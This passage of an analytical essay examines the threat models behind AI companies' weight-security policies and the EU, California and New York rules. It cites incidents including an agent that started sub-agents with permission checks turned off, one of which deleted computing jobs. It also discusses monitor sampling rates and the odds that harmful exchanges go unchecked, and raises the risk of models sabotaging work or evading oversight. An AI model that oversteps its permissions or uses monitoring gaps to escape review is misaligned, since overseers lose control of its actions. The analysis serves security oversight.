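It is also easy to give the attacker full knowledge in a test. The company already has the weights, the code and the people who designed the defence, and Che and colleagues found that their tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading input attacks. Building a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge is harder, and for some kinds of defence nobody has yet managed it. A company can therefore run the full-knowledge test in every case, and use its estimate of p to decide how much to spend on addressing the weaknesses it finds.

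## How assumptions about attackers enter company policy and law

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they promise to protect models with those capabilities. Readers learn little from a promise to protect model weights unless the company also explains who it expects to try to steal them. Anthropic lists attackers it doesn't claim to stop, Google DeepMind builds on one of RAND's security levels, and OpenAI describes attackers in general terms.

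### Anthropic's exclusions

Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that ASL-3 aims to protect weights from most attackers who don't work for a state, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies, and from unsophisticated insiders. It put three groups "explicitly out of scope":

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through new kinds of attack or a compromised insider
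- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can build new attacks on undiscovered software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights.

A footnote in the report defines "sophisticated" insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. The definition is based on access rather than skill, so it includes an engineer who has never hacked anything. With this group excluded, the insiders still in scope are mostly those who would have to break in to reach the weights.

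ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which does cover insiders. Anthropic has defences against the attackers ASL-3 excludes, including a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, but it doesn't claim that these defences would be enough.

Until May 2025, the exclusion of insiders covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history on Anthropic's website (2026). The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for widening it. First, the weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one method that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal the model don't add much risk. Second, for AI that automates AI research, the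 main worry was that the AI itself would sabotage the company, which doesn't require theft.

The first reason is weaker than it looks because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit how many people could use the stolen model. A single thief could publish the weights and make a copy without safeguards available to anyone, much as LLaMA spread across the internet after one leak.

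### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

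The recommendations call for much stronger protection against attackers. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for AI systems that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for systems that can automate AI research. For systems that can automate AI research, companies should also be able to show that insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

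In its own plan for automated research, Anthropic promises to run projects exploring defences against "the world's best-resourced attackers" and to keep complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It doesn't promise SL4. The policy mentions "RAND SL4" as a recommendation, which a reader could easily mistake for a commitment.

Anthropic said when explaining the rewrite that it had always expected some later safeguards, such as stopping states from misusing its models, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. Gekker and colleagues also say that AI companies face state threats that no single company can handle, and the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority. Under Anthropic's recommendations, the list of attackers also depends on regulation, because companies or countries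 bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

The exclusions were still in place in August 2026, when Anthropic published its second risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow, because theft becomes relatively more attractive as companies make it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

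Anthropic's logs are also some way from complete. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check this against. A malicious employee in the same position could have left equally little evidence.

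### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The update raised the security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This standard starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

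RAND assigns those attackers to SL3, so the "plus" fills at least part of the gap between the two levels. How much depends on the measures. Neither addition is designed to defend against states.

Google DeepMind's written policy covers insiders, while Anthropic's excludes the most dangerous ones. This doesn't show that Google's weights are safer, because Anthropic also has measures against insiders, and a company can adopt such measures without claiming that they would stop a determined insider.

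OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, requires safeguards to withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". That phrase covers everyone from a lone amateur to an intelligence agency, so it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the safeguards have to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. High capability in biology or chemistry triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). This omission became more pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI introduced emergency safeguards,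 but Abdullahi wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the bigger test would be whether the next version of the framework made them permanent.

In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

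### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Other companies have to show compliance another way. Of the three sets of rules, the Code is the most explicit about attackers. Each signatory must state which attackers its security aims to stop, and the list must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The protection against insiders must also guard against AI models copying themselves out of the company or sabotaging its work.

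The Code doesn't specify how much access or skill the insider has, so it is debatable whether a company could comply while leaving employees who can access the weights out of its threat model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have substantially the same text, require developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A company could apparently leave state attackers and most insiders out of its threat model and still comply, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed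 it.

| Rules | Attackers they mention | What companies report | Who receives the reports or enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Insiders, non-state outsiders, other attackers the company expects, and AI models | How they use the model, all security measures, and why the remaining risk is acceptable; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | People inside or outside the company; AI models that evade oversight | Risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
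| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general |

Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company might not have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The EU Code, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach in itself.

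None of the three sets of rules requires a particular RAND level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose SL3 as the minimum in a sample framework it published in 2025, which companies could adapt to the EU Code. The Code does require a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice, as METR (2025) notes in a later version of the sample. But if most companies openly exclude capable insiders, going beyond best practice may not require much.

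### Lessons from other industries

Other dangerous industries have had security rules for longer than AI. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American compliance regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their creators believed that market forces alone would not make companies protect themselves well enough.

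The study found that such a regime needs an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. Regimes weak in any one of these had more frequent security gaps. By this standard, the California and New York laws are weak on requirements, because each company writes its own, and on verification, because they rely mainly on companies' own reports.

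Mitch and colleagues compare four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
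| Self-regulation, with voluntary help from government | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. Only the first option explicitly sets protection against states as a goal. It would also add inspections and independent penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in. A voluntary scheme can't require as much, because companies can stay out if they find it too strict.

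How strict regulation should be depends largely on how dangerous frontier AI might become. The researchers say that strict government rules may be justified if it could cause catastrophes, and that a lighter system may be enough if the risks are more modest. But if no company can currently stop a top-priority state operation, a law requiring that level of security would either go unenforced or stop development. A regulator could instead set a date for reaching that standard and require specific measures in the meantime.

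### A proposal for reports on internal use

In April 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposed a single report format that would satisfy the EU, California and New York rules. In each report, a company would argue that its use of its own models is acceptably safe against both insiders and models that misbehave on their own initiative. For each threat, the company would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

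Most of the evidence about models could appear in a public summary. The evidence about insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex:

- **Means:** how much more the internal models help with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether they refuse harmful requests from staff.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how often staff break security rules, and how many people it has flagged for concerning behaviour.
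- **Opportunity:** how many people can query the models, fine-tune them or reach the weights, how many can use versions with fewer safety filters, how the company monitors them, and what happened in past breaches and penetration tests. The tests should include insiders who have help from a foreign intelligence service.

Under the proposal, a company would update its report within 14 days if new evidence undermined its argument, and otherwise every three months. The company would also present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out.

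An argument that a model or an insider lacks the means to do harm weakens as models improve. It can stay valid for longer if it instead rests on their lack of opportunity, and it is strongest if testers regularly try to get around the controls.

A company would only have to show that its internal use doesn't add meaningfully to the risk from publicly available AI, not that the absolute risk is low. This is reasonable for information that anyone can already get elsewhere. But as public models become more dangerous, the same internal model will add less to the total risk, so a company could report that its added risk had fallen even as the total rose. In its policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

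The format also leaves out hackers who have no inside help, so it couldn't replace a full security assessment. The proposal acknowledges that the format's usefulness depends on whether regulators have the skills to judge what they receive.

### How much to publish

The strongest case for openness comes from a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered those platforms. The company has since raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

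Anthropic said it disclosed the mistake partly so that other developers would check for similar gaps. Publishing a list of protected systems can also help a company find its own gaps, because a contractor may notice that their system is missing. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. This was probably the same episode as the online chat group's use of that model.

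The case for withholding details is that a description of who qualifies for access, what the monitors look for and how the company vets staff could help a malicious insider evade these controls. The April proposal points out that companies rarely publish penetration tests for the same reason. It also warns that a misbehaving AI system might read the published material. Anthropic left the simplest ways to disable its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data.

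Publishing details of how a company monitors its AI can reveal weak monitoring to the public, and also to anyone who wants to avoid it. According to rud.is, Anthropic published how much of its internal AI traffic it checks for bad behaviour. One monitor checks 25 percent of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of another kind of traffic. If the checks are random and independent, the probability that this monitor would check none of 100 harmful exchanges of the second kind is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent.

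Details about how a barrier works often help an attacker more than a statement of which attackers it is meant to stop. A state that can build new attacks doesn't learn much from Anthropic's admission that it can't stop them, but customers and legislators do. Companies should therefore publish the attackers they exclude, the kinds of barrier they rely on and the overall test results, and disclose specific weaknesses only to people who can examine them in confidence. By this rule, the April proposal withholds too much. For example, the public would learn a lot from the approximate number of people who can copy the weights, while an insider would learn very little.

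Someone independent should examine whatever a company withholds. In the August report, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of its ten main security controls without identifying the six, so outsiders can't tell which controls to doubt. Anthropic also had an instance of Claude review the draft, though a company's own model is hardly an independent judge. The Next Web reported that the review criticised the complete redaction of one incident and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

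Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and has significant redactions. The reviewers see nearly everything and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also demand a review, though it had not done so by mid-August 2026. At least 200 employees receive fully unredacted reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received them, so the company now assumes it may need to withhold some details from its own staff.

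Outside reviewers also need agreed methods. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and standards for the most demanding security tests second in cost-effectiveness. Both still need to be developed.

### Rewriting a security claim

If a vendor claims, "Our filters prevent our model from helping anyone make a biological weapon," the truth of the claim depends on who "anyone" includes.

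The vendor's claim can hold for a customer, because everything a customer sends goes through the filters, and so does every answer. If skilled testers who know how the filters work can't find a reliable way past them, the vendor has good evidence for the claim.

A vendor's filters don't protect against someone who copies the weights, because a stolen copy runs without them. This is true even of a filter that blocks every attack in tests.

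It also fails for an insider who can switch the filters off. At Anthropic, a single setting meant only for internal use mistakenly turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. About 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with the models on the affected platforms. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of these firms couldn't screen out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

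Nobody seems to have exploited the gap. Anthropic searched the stored conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since staff read few conversations that the model hadn't flagged. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about.

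The contractors didn't have to switch anything off themselves, so an insider can benefit from a disabled filter without having permission to disable it. A threat model that covers only the people who control the setting would miss such insiders.

A simple calculation shows why the vendor shouldn't put all its effort into the filters. Suppose that in a given year a dangerous group has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filters as a customer, a 5 percent chance of obtaining stolen weights and a 5 percent chance of reaching the model with the filters off. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

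1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 10.7 percent.

Halving the first risk reduces the total only to about 10.2 percent, while halving either of the others reduces it to about 8.3 percent. These figures are invented, but a vendor that reports only how well its filters perform against customers could be measuring the smallest of the three risks.

The vendor could replace its original claim with this one, in which the test results are also invented:

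| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A customer who can use only the public service, knows how the filters work and can spend up to three months trying to get past them |
| Asset | The model's ability to give detailed help with making a biological weapon |
| Barrier | Filters that inspect every request and answer on the public service |
| Evidence | Twelve outside specialists with the filters' full design spent three months attacking them. They obtained a few partial answers but found no method that worked reliably. |
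| Not covered | Anyone with a copy of the weights; staff, contractors or intruders who can change the filters or use the model without them; customers with approved exemptions; attacks better than those the specialists found |

The vendor promises much less in this version, but an engineer can test it and a regulator can see what is missing. The vendor would need a separate claim to cover theft, based on limits on outbound data and on who can reach the weights, with evidence from people who tried to take them. It would need another claim to cover insiders, addressing who can change the filters and how quickly someone would notice.

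Regular test requests would provide useful evidence for the claim about insiders. Every day, the vendor could test every route to the model with a harmless request that the filters should always block, and raise an alarm whenever it got an answer. Such a test could have revealed Anthropic's gap within a day instead of eleven months, but only if it had covered the contractors' platforms.
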